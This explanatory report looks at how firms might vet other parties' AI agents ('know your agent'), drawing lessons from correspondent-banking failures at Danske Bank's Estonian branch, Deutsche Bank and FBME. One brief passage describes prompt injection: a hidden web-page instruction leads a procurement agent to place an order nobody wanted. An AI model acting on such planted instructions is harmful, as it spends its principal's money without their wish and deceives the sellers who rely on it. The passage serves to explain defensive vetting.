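# Know-your-agent rules: how firms vet AI agents that act for someone else

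## What it means to vet another party's AI agent

Know your agent (KYA) is a name for the checks a business makes before it deals with somebody else's AI agent. An AI agent here means software built on a language model that plans and acts towards a goal. It can search a catalogue, negotiate a price, fill in an order form and pay. The name is modelled on "know your customer" (KYC), the legal duty of banks and similar firms to check who their customers are and what risk they pose. KYA is much newer, and the people who use the phrase do not yet agree on what the checks should include.

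Take an ordinary order. At two in the morning a wholesaler of medical supplies receives a request for 400 cases of nitrile gloves, delivery to a warehouse on Thursday, payment thirty days after invoice. A procurement agent sent it, and the order names a chain of dental clinics as the buyer. The wholesaler has the gloves. If it ships them, it has in effect lent the buyer the price of 400 cases for a month, and it does not know:

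- whether the clinics exist, and who owns them;
- whether the agent works for the clinics or for someone borrowing their name;
- which firm runs the agent, and whether that firm could switch it off;
- whether anyone at the clinics wanted gloves, or this many, or on credit;
- whether an outsider tricked the agent into ordering;
- whom to ring on Wednesday if the order looks wrong, and who owes the money if the clinics disown it.

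A human buyer leaves some of this open too, but a firm can talk to her and find her at work, and she could lose her job for acting improperly. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) reduces the list to three questions: which agent is this, who is it acting for, and did they tell it to do this?

### Four parties to one order

The clinics are the principal, the party the agent acts for. The operator is the firm that runs the agent. The model maker trained the language model inside it. The wholesaler is the accepting firm, which must decide whether to deal with an outside agent (standards documents call it the relying party).

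One company often fills several of these roles. When a shopper has ChatGPT buy a kettle, OpenAI is both operator and model maker, and the shopper is the principal. A bank that builds its own purchasing agent on a licensed model is both principal and operator. A marketplace is an operator when it sends its agent to buy from other shops and an accepting firm when other people's agents try to buy from it, so it may want quite different rules for the two situations.

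Firms can also buy their agents ready-made. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a growing trade in agents as a service, often with the supplier's engineers working inside the customer's business. The clinics may then know little about how their own agent works, and the wholesaler may have trouble finding out whether the clinics or the supplier actually runs it.

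The name of the model's maker does little to identify the buyer behind an agent, because many buyers use models from the same few makers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which three companies made up 44 per cent of all the model providers that UK financial firms named.

Software can't owe anyone money either. Gong holds that legal responsibility stays with the person or firm behind the agent, however many programs are in between, and Birch reminds merchants that agents have no money, rights or liabilities. Vetting an agent therefore has to include vetting the person or firm behind it.

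### What banks already do

Banks have had decades of practice at vetting somebody. In outline, KYC has five steps.

1. The bank identifies the customer. In the United States it must collect at least a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number from a person, and verify them. From a company, a bank in the European Union wants the registered name and address and proof of incorporation.
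2. It finds the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. The American rule of 2016 covers anyone with a stake of 25 per cent or more, plus an individual who controls the company.
3. It asks what the account is for and judges the risk. A tangled ownership structure or a business that runs on cash brings further questions, for instance about where the money came from.
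4. It screens the customer, which means comparing the names with lists of sanctioned or barred persons and looking for signs of crime.
5. It monitors the account for as long as the account is open, compares the payments with what the customer said to expect, and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.

A bank in the European Union that cannot complete these steps must turn the business away and end any existing relationship.

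Two things change when the party being vetted is an agent. First, most sellers of ordinary goods have no KYC duty and have left that work to the banks and card networks that move the money. Second, KYC works best when customers act for themselves. When a customer acts for others, as when one bank makes payments for another bank's customers (correspondent banking), the five steps may cover only the party the firm deals with directly. An agent always acts for someone else, so KYA always has to deal with this harder case.

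### The five checks

Gong divides KYA into five checks. Applied to the gloves, they look like this:

| Check | Question | What the wholesaler might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who runs the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | A lasting identifier for the agent, the operator's name, the clinics' company registration |
| Capability | What can the agent do, and with what model and tools? | The model version, a list of tools, test results, operating limits |
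| Authority | What may the agent do? | Permission from the clinics to buy medical supplies up to a stated sum, and a way to withdraw it |
| Provenance | How did this order come about? | The original instruction, the stock figures and the steps that led to 400 cases |
| Recourse | Who can stop, dispute or put right the order? | A named person at the clinics, a pause control, a procedure for disputes, perhaps insurance |

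Gong stresses the distinction between capability and authority most. An agent that holds the clinics' passwords and payment details can buy a delivery van, but having a password does not show that the clinics allow the purchase. This is why there is interest in mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to do.

A mandate doesn't establish whether anyone wanted a particular order, and provenance is meant to fill that gap. Suppose the clinics allow orders of up to 500 cases, and the agent reads a web page on which someone has hidden an instruction to order 400, a trick security researchers call prompt injection. If the agent places the order, it is acting within its authority even though nobody at the clinics wanted the cases.

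Gong's framework suits a financial firm overseeing its own agents better than it suits an outsider. The wholesaler can check an identifier and a mandate before the lorry leaves, but it cannot see the clinics' logs, and the clinics would be foolish to open them to every supplier. Gong's remedy is an "evidence envelope", a bundle of records linking the mandate, budget, quote, payment and delivery receipt. The firm keeps it and shows it to auditors or supervisors where required. No common format exists yet, so an accepting firm mostly has to take provenance on trust, which makes recourse more important.

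Checking an agent's identity may also establish little. Gong reports research by Xiong and colleagues on registries that follow ERC-8004, a scheme for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Many of the entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them. Even a real entry can quickly become outdated, because an operator can swap the model or the tools overnight and keep the identifier. Gong, like the banks, therefore wants monitoring to continue after the first check. An operator can also discard an identifier. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that the threat of dismissal does not deter them. A bad record helps the next accepting firm only if it is linked to the operator or the principal.

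### Where the phrase comes from

In *KYA*, Quadri (2026) credits the phrase "know your agent" to Tomer Jordi Chaffer, a law student at McGill University, who used it in the title of a 2025 paper on identity for AI agents. Others may well have come up with it independently, since it is a natural variation on "know your customer" (KYC). Chaffer acknowledges KYC as his model, and he calls for every agent to have a verifiable digital identity, a record of its behaviour, and rules embedded in its code.

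In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) drew on his background in blockchain projects to propose tokens bound permanently to one agent. The tokens would record the agent's origin and conduct and serve as a security deposit. An agent would put up tokens before a risky task and lose some of them if it misbehaved, and a panel of people would hear contested cases. Chaffer called the scheme purely theoretical, but it tries to address who pays when an agent misbehaves, which many lists of KYA checks leave out.

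By September 2026 the phrase "know your agent" had reached the banks. Gordon (2026) reports in *Know your agent* that Ant International, the payments arm of the Chinese group Ant, had begun work with Mastercard and Visa on a way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise one another's trusted agents. Definitions still differ. Zhuoqun Bian, who heads another Ant company, asks who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. The definition in PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* has four parts: identity, permission, accountability for every action, and continuous monitoring. Quadri's version is a software package that scores human users and automated accounts as well as agents. Gong's list is the most complete of these and the only one that makes recourse a separate check.

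### Three settings

How much of this vetting an accepting firm must do itself depends on how much governance it already shares with the other side. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If the clinics and the wholesaler belonged to the same group, head office would have set the agent's permissions and would know whose it was, so nobody would have to check. Plenty could still go wrong, such as an error spreading from one agent to the next.

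Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, by mutual agreement or because a mediating party sets them. The wholesaler might sell through a procurement marketplace that admits only registered agents. The marketplace then does most of the vetting when it admits an agent. The wholesaler has to judge how good that check was, what it covered, and whether the marketplace has any reason to turn paying members away.

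In open environments, such as when an order comes in through the wholesaler's public website, no common authority exists. In Reid and colleagues' account, the firm starts from distrust, verifies what it can, and limits the damage from what it can't verify.

Vetting matters most in the federated and open settings, where firms have the least practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that most agents either worked inside the business under human review or dealt with the public within very tight limits. Consumers, however, can approve their own agents without going through a compliance department, and these agents had begun to use companies' customer services. A firm that has never deployed an agent externally may therefore still have to deal with agents from outside.

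### Signatures and keys

Most schemes for recognising an unfamiliar agent depend on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign the glove order, the clinics' software reduces the text to a short fingerprint and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, which it sends with the order. The wholesaler's software then runs a calculation on the order, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if all three match. If someone changed 400 cases to 4,000 after the order was signed, the calculation would fail. Nobody has a practical way of working out the private key from the public one, so a valid signature means that someone who held the private key signed exactly this text. To find out whose key it is, the wholesaler needs a third party that has tied the key to a name, in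 a certificate or a public directory, and that revokes the key if someone steals it. A copy of a genuine order would also pass the test, so signed messages usually include a time and a number that can be used only once.

The same method works for mandates and for credentials, which are signed statements about an agent or its principal that others can verify. A signature can show that the wording hasn't changed, but not that the statement is true. Birch calls a credential "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the authority behind it starts with a shell company.

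### How much agents buy today

The sums that AI agents spend are still small. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly 0.05%.

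Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts agent orders in that season at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, gives no absolute count, and a multiple that large suggests the 2025 number was very small. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. If Stripe's agent orders were similar in size, $20 million would be about 90,000 orders.

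How well a shop can vet an agent depends partly on how the agent places its order. Some agents use a commerce protocol, through which the shop gives the agent access to its checkout. Others browse the shop's ordinary pages and fill in forms as a person would. Agent orders have grown mainly through ordinary pages, where the shop learns least about who is buying. These pages' share of agent orders on Forter's network rose from 15 per cent in the week of 7 September to 80 per cent in the week of 23 November. In between, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that buys through ordinary pages and soon accounted for about half of all agent orders. Unless such an agent signs its requests, as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol allows, the shop may mistake it for a human customer or a hostile bot.

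Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for shopping, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions. Orders between companies, like the one for gloves, are harder to count, but Birch expects them to form a growing share.

### Four questions

Banks, company registrars, card networks and courts have all had to check people who act for someone else. We can judge how well those checks worked by asking four questions.

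The wholesaler may rely on a marketplace to vouch for the agent, while the marketplace relies on the operator, and the operator relies on whatever the clinics typed into a sign-up form. The agent may also have passed the job to a sub-agent, which lengthens the delegation chain (the sequence of parties that each act on authority from the one before).

If the vouching was wrong and the clinics never ordered the gloves, the loss may fall on the wholesaler, the operator, the clinics or an insurer. A party that vouches has little reason to check carefully if it bears none of the loss from its mistakes.

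Vetting can shut out small or unfamiliar operators, because refusing them is often cheaper than checking them. Banks have dropped whole classes of customer for this reason, a practice known as de-risking.

A buyer the wholesaler would refuse if it knew their name can avoid detection by ordering through a front company, an account in someone else's name, or an agent that passes for an ordinary shopper.

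## Deutsche Bank, Danske Estonia and FBME: vetting a bank that acts for others

A furniture maker in Tallinn owes a timber merchant in Brazil $80,000. The furniture maker's bank has no branch in the United States, so it sends the payment through a dollar account it keeps with a large bank in New York.

1. The furniture maker tells its bank to pay, and the bank takes the equivalent in euros from the firm's account.
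2. The Tallinn bank sends a payment instruction to New York.
3. The New York bank takes $80,000 out of the Tallinn bank's dollar account and passes it to the timber merchant's bank.

This is correspondent banking, in which the New York bank is the correspondent and the Tallinn bank is the respondent. The correspondent sees the names and the sum in the instruction, but it has never met the furniture maker and has no contract with it. It has vetted the Tallinn bank and relies on that bank to have vetted the furniture maker. A wholesaler that accepts an AI agent's order because it trusts the agent's operator is in much the same position.

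A savings bank on an Estonian island might make only a handful of dollar payments a month, so a New York bank would probably not find it worth vetting. The savings bank opens an account with the Tallinn bank instead. When a fisherman orders an outboard motor from Florida, his payment goes from the savings bank to the Tallinn bank and on to New York. Bankers call the savings bank "nested" or "downstream" because it reaches New York through another bank's account. If the Tallinn bank leaves the savings bank's name out of the payment instruction, the New York bank may not know the savings bank exists.

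Nesting is lawful, and small banks need it. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, wrote *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking 2022* (2022) as guidance for its own industry. The guidance gives the example of a regional savings bank that serves the local savings banks in its area. Without such links, customers of small banks would find it harder to trade abroad or send money across borders.

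### What a correspondent has to check

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets the standard for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF's Recommendations (2012), which it last updated in June 2026, take effect through each country's own laws. Recommendation 13 deals with correspondent banking across borders. In the wording published by the CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, a correspondent must do five things on top of the normal checks on a customer:

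- (a) learn enough about the respondent to understand its business fully, and find out from public sources what reputation it has, how good its supervision is, and whether any authority has investigated or disciplined it over money laundering or terrorist financing;
- (b) assess the respondent's own controls against both;
- (c) obtain senior management's approval before the relationship starts;
- (d) understand clearly which bank is responsible for what;
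- (e) for "payable-through accounts", be satisfied that the respondent has vetted the customers who use the account directly, and that it can hand over information about them on request.

With an ordinary correspondent account, the furniture maker gives its instruction to the Tallinn bank, which can refuse to pass it on. With a payable-through account, the furniture maker could write cheques directly on the New York account, without going through the Tallinn bank. This is why element (e) concerns individual customers, while the other four concern only the respondent.

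Recommendation 13 also forbids correspondents to deal with shell banks and requires them to satisfy themselves that no respondent lets a shell bank use its account. A shell bank has no physical presence in the country that licensed it and belongs to no properly supervised financial group. To count as physically present, a bank must have someone with real authority working in the country, not just a local representative or a few junior staff.

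None of this told banks how far down the chain they had to look. Some feared they had to know their customers' customers, and FATF came to list that confusion among the reasons banks were closing correspondent accounts. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) clarified that a correspondent need not vet its respondent's customers. It monitors the payments instead. When one looks odd, it asks the respondent about it, and may ask how long the respondent has known the customer, who owns the customer, where the money came from, and what the payment was for. A late or vague answer gives the correspondent grounds to report the payment to the authorities and reconsider the relationship. In practice the correspondent usually asks after the payment has gone through, so an honest answer may protect only later payments.

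FATF asks for more when a respondent serves nested banks. The respondent should disclose that they exist and where they do business, and should name every party in its payment instructions. The correspondent should understand how the respondent controls these relationships and have some means of detecting undisclosed nested banks. The guidance is not binding, but it shows what supervisors had in mind. The Wolfsberg Group adds questions about the number and type of nested banks and whether the respondent examines their controls. It also suggests comparing what a respondent said about its own controls with how they work in practice.

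American regulators take a similar approach. According to JD Supra's *Treasury and Other Agencies Issue Guidance to Banks on Correspondent Accounts*, the Treasury and the federal bank regulators confirmed in August 2016 that US banks have no general duty to vet a foreign bank's customers. But they must vet and monitor the foreign bank itself, which includes finding out what kinds of customers and markets it serves. New York's regulator also expects written procedures for checking whether other foreign banks are using a respondent's account.

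### Who was using the Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired an Estonian business when it bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007. Much of that business served companies and people based outside Estonia, many of them in Russia. These non-resident customers wanted to pay in dollars, so the Estonian business needed correspondent banks in New York. Deutsche Bank became one of them in October 2007.

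The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022, gives the best account of who the customers were. Many were shell companies, which had no real business of their own and hid the people behind them. Several were registered in Britain and moved millions of dollars through the branch while reporting no income or holdings to the British company registry. Branch employees sometimes created the shell companies and charged the customer a "consulting fee". Other customers were unregulated money-transfer firms outside Estonia, which made payments for third parties that the branch could not identify. Even a complete list of the branch's customers would therefore have left out some of the people whose money was moving.

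Some had a fairly harmless reason to hide. In 2015 a manager at the branch told an American bank that Russian owners used shell companies to get better terms from trading firms that might be wary of Russians. Others were probably criminals. In 2007 the Central Bank of Russia wrote to Danske about billions of roubles a month in payments for goods that never crossed a border, and suggested that this was money laundering. Danske's own investigation later linked billions of dollars of the branch's payments to laundering and other criminal schemes.

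DW cites a 2018 internal report that counted 15,000 non-resident clients and some €200 billion in transactions, with about 23 per cent of the incoming money from Russia. Danske could not establish where the money had originally come from. The non-resident business was very profitable. It produced more than half of the profits the branch ever made, and as much as 99 per cent between 2009 and 2016 according to the complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2022).

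### Eight years of warnings

Between 2007 and 2015, Deutsche Bank cleared more than $267 billion for Danske Bank's Estonian branch, in 1,638,844 transactions. At least $150 billion came from Russia and other former Soviet states. These figures are from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44*, a July 2020 settlement that cost Deutsche Bank $150 million. The order draws on Deutsche Bank's own files, so it shows what the bank's staff knew at each stage. Staff scored customers for risk from one to ten and counted eight and above as high.

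| Date | What Deutsche Bank knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | High-risk country and customers, many alerts | Opened the account and scored the branch 8 |
| June 2008 | More alerts about non-residents with Russian links | Met the branch, which promised to move away from such customers |
| November 2009 | No real improvement, despite training that Deutsche Bank gave the branch's staff in July | Raised the score to 9 |
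| September 2010 | Suspicious payments and inquiries from law enforcement | Raised the score to 10, the maximum |
| April 2011 | Continuing concern about non-residents | Warned that it might close the account |
| November 2013 | More suspicious payments, a branch "not cooperative enough" | Debated closure and stayed |
| September 2014 | Some reforms, but a compliance director advised closure if matters got worse | Stayed |
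| October 2015 | 87 suspicious transactions that year | Ended the relationship |

The clearest chance to close the account came in November 2013, when the compliance director, who had just visited the branch, drafted a memorandum that found a "basis for closure". As a middle course, the draft proposed accepting only payments sent by residents of Estonia, which would have kept the furniture maker and dropped the shell companies. As far as the regulator could tell, the director did not send the draft to anyone while the account was open. Two weeks later, the director argued at a meeting for keeping the branch as a client and reducing the risk.

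Deutsche Bank stayed because the branch mattered to its worldwide business with Danske and because it believed it could control the risk. Its relationship manager later also argued that people who live under corrupt governments have good reasons to keep their money abroad. That is surely true of some of them, and it is a fair objection to cutting off every non-resident, but it doesn't help a correspondent bank that can't tell those people from launderers.

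Deutsche Bank identified 340 suspicious payments involving the branch's dollar accounts, or about one in 4,800. The low number is a weak defense of Deutsche Bank because it counts only the payments that looked wrong to the bank, and a transfer between two unknown companies for "computer parts" looks like any other. The information that mattered was who the branch's customers were, how often investigators asked about them, and how little the branch improved.

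JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, served the same branch and left in 2013. Berthelsen (2020) reports in *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase* that it left because a high share of the accounts belonged to customers outside Estonia. Deutsche Bank had been worrying about those customers since 2008. JPMorgan wasn't necessarily wiser, though. Its main regulator had faulted its checks early in 2013 and ordered it to fix them, and it dropped many risky banks that year (a later section covers how banks withdrew from such relationships). Deutsche Bank apparently wasn't under similar pressure from a regulator at that point, at least over this branch.

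### FBME and the owner it would not name

FBME, the Federal Bank of the Middle East, operated from Cyprus but was registered in the Cayman Islands from 1986. After the attacks of September 2001, the Cayman Islands began to require every bank on its register to have a physical presence there. Instead of complying, FBME's management moved the registration to Tanzania and kept the headquarters in Cyprus.

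Deutsche Bank inherited a largely unused FBME account when it bought another bank in 1999, and the relationship became active in 2004. By 2005 Deutsche Bank knew that FBME's compliance officer had two staff and a partly manual monitoring system. It had also heard allegations from other banks linking FBME to money laundering for Russian organised crime. It rated FBME's Cyprus business as high-risk and kept FBME as a customer.

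An internal memorandum from 2005 records part of Deutsche Bank's reasoning. The central bank of Cyprus had told Deutsche Bank that FBME's checks were excellent. Deutsche Bank also reasoned that American and European laws limited FBME's ability to launder money even if it wanted to. This is an odd argument, because those laws work only if banks such as Deutsche Bank enforce them.

In March 2007 Deutsche Bank asked FBME about one of its customers, an offshore company that traded in securities. FBME replied that it had identified the beneficial owner but that Cypriot confidentiality law barred it from naming the person without a court order. Three years later Deutsche Bank flagged another payment by the same company, noticed that it had asked before, and carried on. After Deutsche Bank decided in 2014 to end its relationship with FBME, the US government determined that the owner was a Russian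 businessman with ties to a Syrian research facility that developed non-conventional weapons.

FBME may have been telling the truth about Cypriot law. That makes little difference to the correspondent bank, which lacks the same information whether the respondent is legally barred from answering or refuses to. Deutsche Bank could have refused that company's payments and kept FBME as a client, but the New York State Department of Financial Services records no such step.

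In total, Deutsche Bank cleared more than $618 billion for FBME in 478,379 dollar transactions. From 2008 it identified 826 suspicious transactions. On 15 July 2014 the US Treasury named FBME a bank "of primary money laundering concern" and proposed to cut it off from American banks. Within three days Deutsche Bank decided to end the relationship. By then it was the largest of the few Western banks still serving FBME. JPMorgan had left in 2009, after FBME repeatedly failed to explain transactions. FBME has disputed the Treasury's allegations, according to Berthelsen.

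### The answers Danske gave

Deutsche Bank asked questions and got poor answers. The main evidence for a more sympathetic view of correspondent banks is that other American banks were given false answers even though they asked better questions. The Department of Justice describes three US banks without naming them. Judging by the dates, the first appears to be JPMorgan and the second Deutsche Bank, but the detailed accounts of deception concern the first and third.

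The first bank visited the branch in September 2008. Employees there falsely told it that they met every customer face to face in Estonia and had no office in Moscow. They also admitted that when the American bank queried a customer, the branch would advise that customer to split its business among two or three companies to evade the American bank's monitoring. The bank protested. Danske's head office replied that there had been a misunderstanding, and that splitting a business up could make it more transparent.

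The practice continued. In December 2011 the first bank asked the branch about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with parties under US sanctions, and whether the branch knew anything about the company's affiliates. The branch said no, though the company's owner had three other accounts there. When the bank then told the branch to stop sending the company's payments, the branch replied that the company no longer had an account. The company had in fact closed the account itself, and its owner kept using the other three. After an employee of the American bank discovered this kind of manoeuvre, she changed the bank's procedures so that a respondent that dropped a customer had to confirm in writing that it had dropped the owner too.

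In the summer of 2013 the first bank decided to end the relationship. It let Danske close the account voluntarily because it wanted to keep its business with the rest of the group, which made the reason for the closure easier to hide. Danske approached a third American bank, saying it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers.

The third bank did much of what Recommendation 13 calls for. It asked for an overview of the customers, including those outside Estonia, and for confirmation that the branch's controls met Danish standards. A Danske employee warned colleagues that they couldn't give that confirmation, but the head of compliance declared in an internal email that the branch met the standard. He noted in the same email that the branch did not screen incoming payments for sanctions, and reasoned that the American bank, which was itself relying on Danske's checks, would stop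 any bad ones through its own screening.

The branch then claimed in the questionnaires that it had no high-risk customers, knew on whose behalf its customers were paying, and monitored transactions automatically. The third bank opened the account in October 2013. It planned a visit to Estonia the next year but cancelled it after a reassuring meeting with a Danske compliance executive. In 2015 it asked Danske to keep all shell-company payments away from its account. Danske instead sent more, because the second bank had stopped taking them.

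Danske's management and supervisors also received false assurances about the Estonian branch. In 2012 the Danish financial supervisor asked Danske about the branch, and branch staff wrote a memorandum praising their own controls. Danske's head of compliance repeated much of it to the supervisor without checking it. By April 2013, he told colleagues, the supervisor was worried because it had assured the American authorities that Danske met Danish requirements. An American official reading that assurance would have had little idea how much of the Danish supervisor's information came from the branch itself.

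The failures came to light because somebody looked at the customer files. A senior employee of the branch alerted head office in December 2013, and Danske sent in its own auditors early the next year. Within days, they found shell companies with false or missing information and almost no vetting. Earlier internal audits, nearly all carried out by Estonian employees, had missed this. Danske told neither the American banks nor any authority about the whistleblower until the Danish supervisor asked at the end of 2017. It wound the business down slowly and sent roughly another $40 billion of non-residents' payments through the United States between 2014 and 2016.

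### Who paid

Danske paid far more than Deutsche Bank. According to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. The department agreed to credit about $850 million of payments to Danish authorities and the SEC. Danske's separate $413 million settlement with the SEC was for misleading its investors.

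The $160 billion in the US federal case covers payments by non-resident customers through all three US banks. New York's figure of $267 billion covers everything Deutsche Bank cleared for the branch, so the two totals don't measure the same thing. The federal case treated the US banks as victims of fraud, while the New York regulator held Deutsche Bank at fault. These findings are compatible, because a bank can be deceived and still know enough to end the relationship.

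Deutsche Bank's $150 million penalty covered its dealings with both banks and with a third customer, the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The penalty was about 17 cents for every thousand dollars of the $885 billion that Deutsche Bank cleared for the two banks. The comparison is rough because Deutsche Bank earned only fees on that money, and the regulator did not publish the amount. Still, MLex judged the penalty relatively light in *Deutsche Bank's Epstein, Danske settlement flashy for regulator, relatively cheap for bank*. The regulator gave the bank substantial credit for cooperating and for fixes it had already begun. Deutsche Bank acknowledged weaknesses in its oversight of the two banks and said it had found no intentional effort to help anyone break the law.

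These penalties were the main loss either bank faced from bad vetting. A correspondent debits the respondent's account before it pays, so it loses no more on a laundered payment than on a legitimate one. The harm falls on the victims of the crime that produced the money, and they have no contract with anyone in the chain. Without regulators' fines, correspondents would have little financial reason to ask who the customers were.

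### Missing information, or information nobody used

Much of the damage at the first American bank came from missing information. The bank asked about owners and affiliates and got lies, and employees who dealt with the branch later said they would have recommended ending the relationship immediately if they had known the truth. But the branch had disclosed in 2008 that it helped customers avoid monitoring, and the bank accepted a weak denial.

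Deutsche Bank failed mostly by not acting on what it knew. It was aware that it didn't know who owned the shell companies, and it gave the branch a ten, the worst score on its scale, five years before ending the relationship. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Deutsche Bank pays New York $150 million for dealings with Jeffrey Epstein* (2020), the head of the New York regulator faulted the bank for poorly monitoring customers it had itself rated high-risk. More specifically, according to the order, Deutsche Bank had no sufficiently clear rule for when a run of high scores or suspicious payments should lead it to end a relationship. A ten led to more meetings and training for the branch, and another review the next year.

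The order's findings need some caution, because it is a settlement written after the scandal broke and no court tested them. Deutsche Bank's patience also resembles what FATF would recommend in 2016, which was that correspondents talk to a weak respondent, help it improve, and try milder measures before closing the account. Regulators who punish banks for staying and criticise them for leaving leave them with a difficult judgement. But the guidance also requires a bank to end a relationship when it cannot manage the risk, and it treats conditions and limits on service as measures to try before then. Deutsche Bank's own director had drafted a suitable limit in 2013 but never took it beyond the draft.

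The Epstein accounts support this reading, because there was no intermediary to blame. Deutsche Bank knew about Epstein's conviction when it took him on in 2013 and rated him high-risk. In 2015 a committee set conditions on the relationship, but most of the staff who managed his accounts never received them. A compliance officer took the conditions to mean that staff should look for payments that were unusual for Epstein. In 2017 a colleague therefore cleared payments to a Russian model and a publicity agent because such activity was "normal for this client". Monitoring of this kind can only catch changes in a customer's behaviour, so it misses misconduct that was there from the start.

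Between 2013 and 2017 Epstein's lawyer withdrew cash from Epstein's accounts 97 times, always $7,500, the most the bank would give to an authorised person other than the account holder. No withdrawal exceeded the limit, but together they came to more than $700,000. A spending limit in an AI agent's mandate has the same weakness if it applies to each order and nobody adds the orders up.

### Relying on an operator's word

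The wholesaler from the opening section would be in Deutsche Bank's position if it took orders from agents run by a large operator with thousands of business customers. It could not vet all those customers, and on FATF's reasoning it shouldn't have to. It could ask how the operator checks them, and the operator would no doubt send a well-written policy, but the policy wouldn't show whether the operator follows it. In 2007 the Estonian supervisor found that the written rules at Danske's branch mostly complied with the law, but that the branch followed them only formally.

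The wholesaler would learn more from a sample of files than from the operator's policy. It might pick ten past orders and ask the operator to show who each buyer was and how the operator had confirmed that. Danske's auditors saw in a few customer files what years of questionnaires and meetings had not revealed. An operator may have privacy reasons to refuse, as FBME said it had. An independent auditor could then check the files instead, provided the operator's own staff don't write the audit.

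Some checks need no cooperation from the intermediary. A correspondent could see the names of British companies that were moving millions of dollars, and could have checked the accounts those companies had filed, which showed no activity. The wholesaler can likewise look up the dental clinics, ring them on a number it found itself, and ask whether the delivery address is a clinic. Public registers have weaknesses too. A field experiment described in the next section found that the firms that set up companies often don't check who the owner is.

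When the wholesaler refuses a buyer, it should refuse the principal, not just the agent or the account. An operator can truthfully report that it has closed an account while the same buyer returns through another. This is likely to be a bigger problem for KYA than it was for banks, because new agents cost far less to set up than new shell companies. The wholesaler can use the American bank's remedy and ask the operator to confirm in writing that it has dropped the person behind the account. It would also want to know whether the operator's customers pass jobs to agents of their own, since that amounts to nesting.

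It also helps to decide in advance how to respond to a bad answer. If the operator won't name a buyer, the wholesaler might take payment before delivery or cap the order at 20 cases. If the operator gives a false answer twice, the wholesaler might stop dealing with it. Otherwise, the firm will make these decisions while looking at the revenue, as Deutsche Bank did when it weighed one branch against its worldwide business with Danske.

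Unlike a correspondent bank, the wholesaler has its own reason to check when it ships on credit, because it loses 400 cases of gloves if the clinics don't exist. That reason disappears once the buyer pays in advance. If a front company for a sanctioned buyer prepays, the wholesaler loses nothing on the day, so it has as little incentive to ask who is really buying as a correspondent bank would have without the fines.

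## A field experiment on shell companies: who checks the owner

A wholesaler that finds the dental clinics in a company register knows that someone filed a form to register them, but not who controls them, because the people named on the form may be stand-ins.

In December 2009 the Thai authorities searched a cargo plane in Bangkok and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company, whose listed director was Lu Zhang, had leased the plane. *Global Shell Games*, a 2014 book by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, recounts that a New Zealand court convicted her of 74 counts of giving a false address but soon released her because she clearly knew of no other crimes. GT Group, the firm that set up the company, had otherwise acted legally under New Zealand law. Investigators had no record of who had wanted the plane.

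### How the name and the owner come apart

The law treats a company as a person that can own property, hold a bank account and sign contracts. Most shell companies are lawful, and many only hold shares in other companies, but an owner can also hide behind one in four steps.

1. The person in control contacts a formation firm, which sets up companies for a living, and pays between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.
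2. The firm files a form with the company register. For an extra fee it supplies a nominee director, a professional stand-in who may hold the same post in hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them.
3. The register records the form and issues a certificate of incorporation.
4. The company uses the certificate to open a bank account, rent a warehouse or sign up with a firm that runs AI agents.

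The person in control deals only with the formation firm. A bank that asks for the certificate receives a genuine document that doesn't mention him. If the formation firm never asked for his passport, no later check can recover the missing information. One such firm told the researchers that under its confidentiality policy, "no information is taken, so none can be given".

The FATF's rules require every country to make sure its authorities can find a company's beneficial owner. In principle, the police could trace the owner, or the company register could record the owner's name. But police powers stop at the border, and in 2012 the researchers knew of only one register, Jersey's, that held owners' names, which left the firms that set up companies to identify the owners.

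### 7,466 emails

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, three political scientists, tested whether firms that set up companies ask who their customers are. They searched the web for such firms and found 3,773 in 182 countries, almost half of them American. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent the firms 7,466 emails in 2010 and 2011. In each email, they wrote that the consultant wanted to set up a company and valued confidentiality, and in nearly all of them they asked which identity documents the firm would need. The researchers published the results in a 2012 report, *Global Shell Games*.

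The emails came in twelve versions, which the researchers assigned at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Other versions added a sentence about the rules or an offer of money, or described a different consultant. One consultant lived in Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement, which should have suggested corruption. Another was a Lebanese citizen in Saudi Arabia who advised Muslim charities, which international guidelines treat as a sign of possible terrorist financing.

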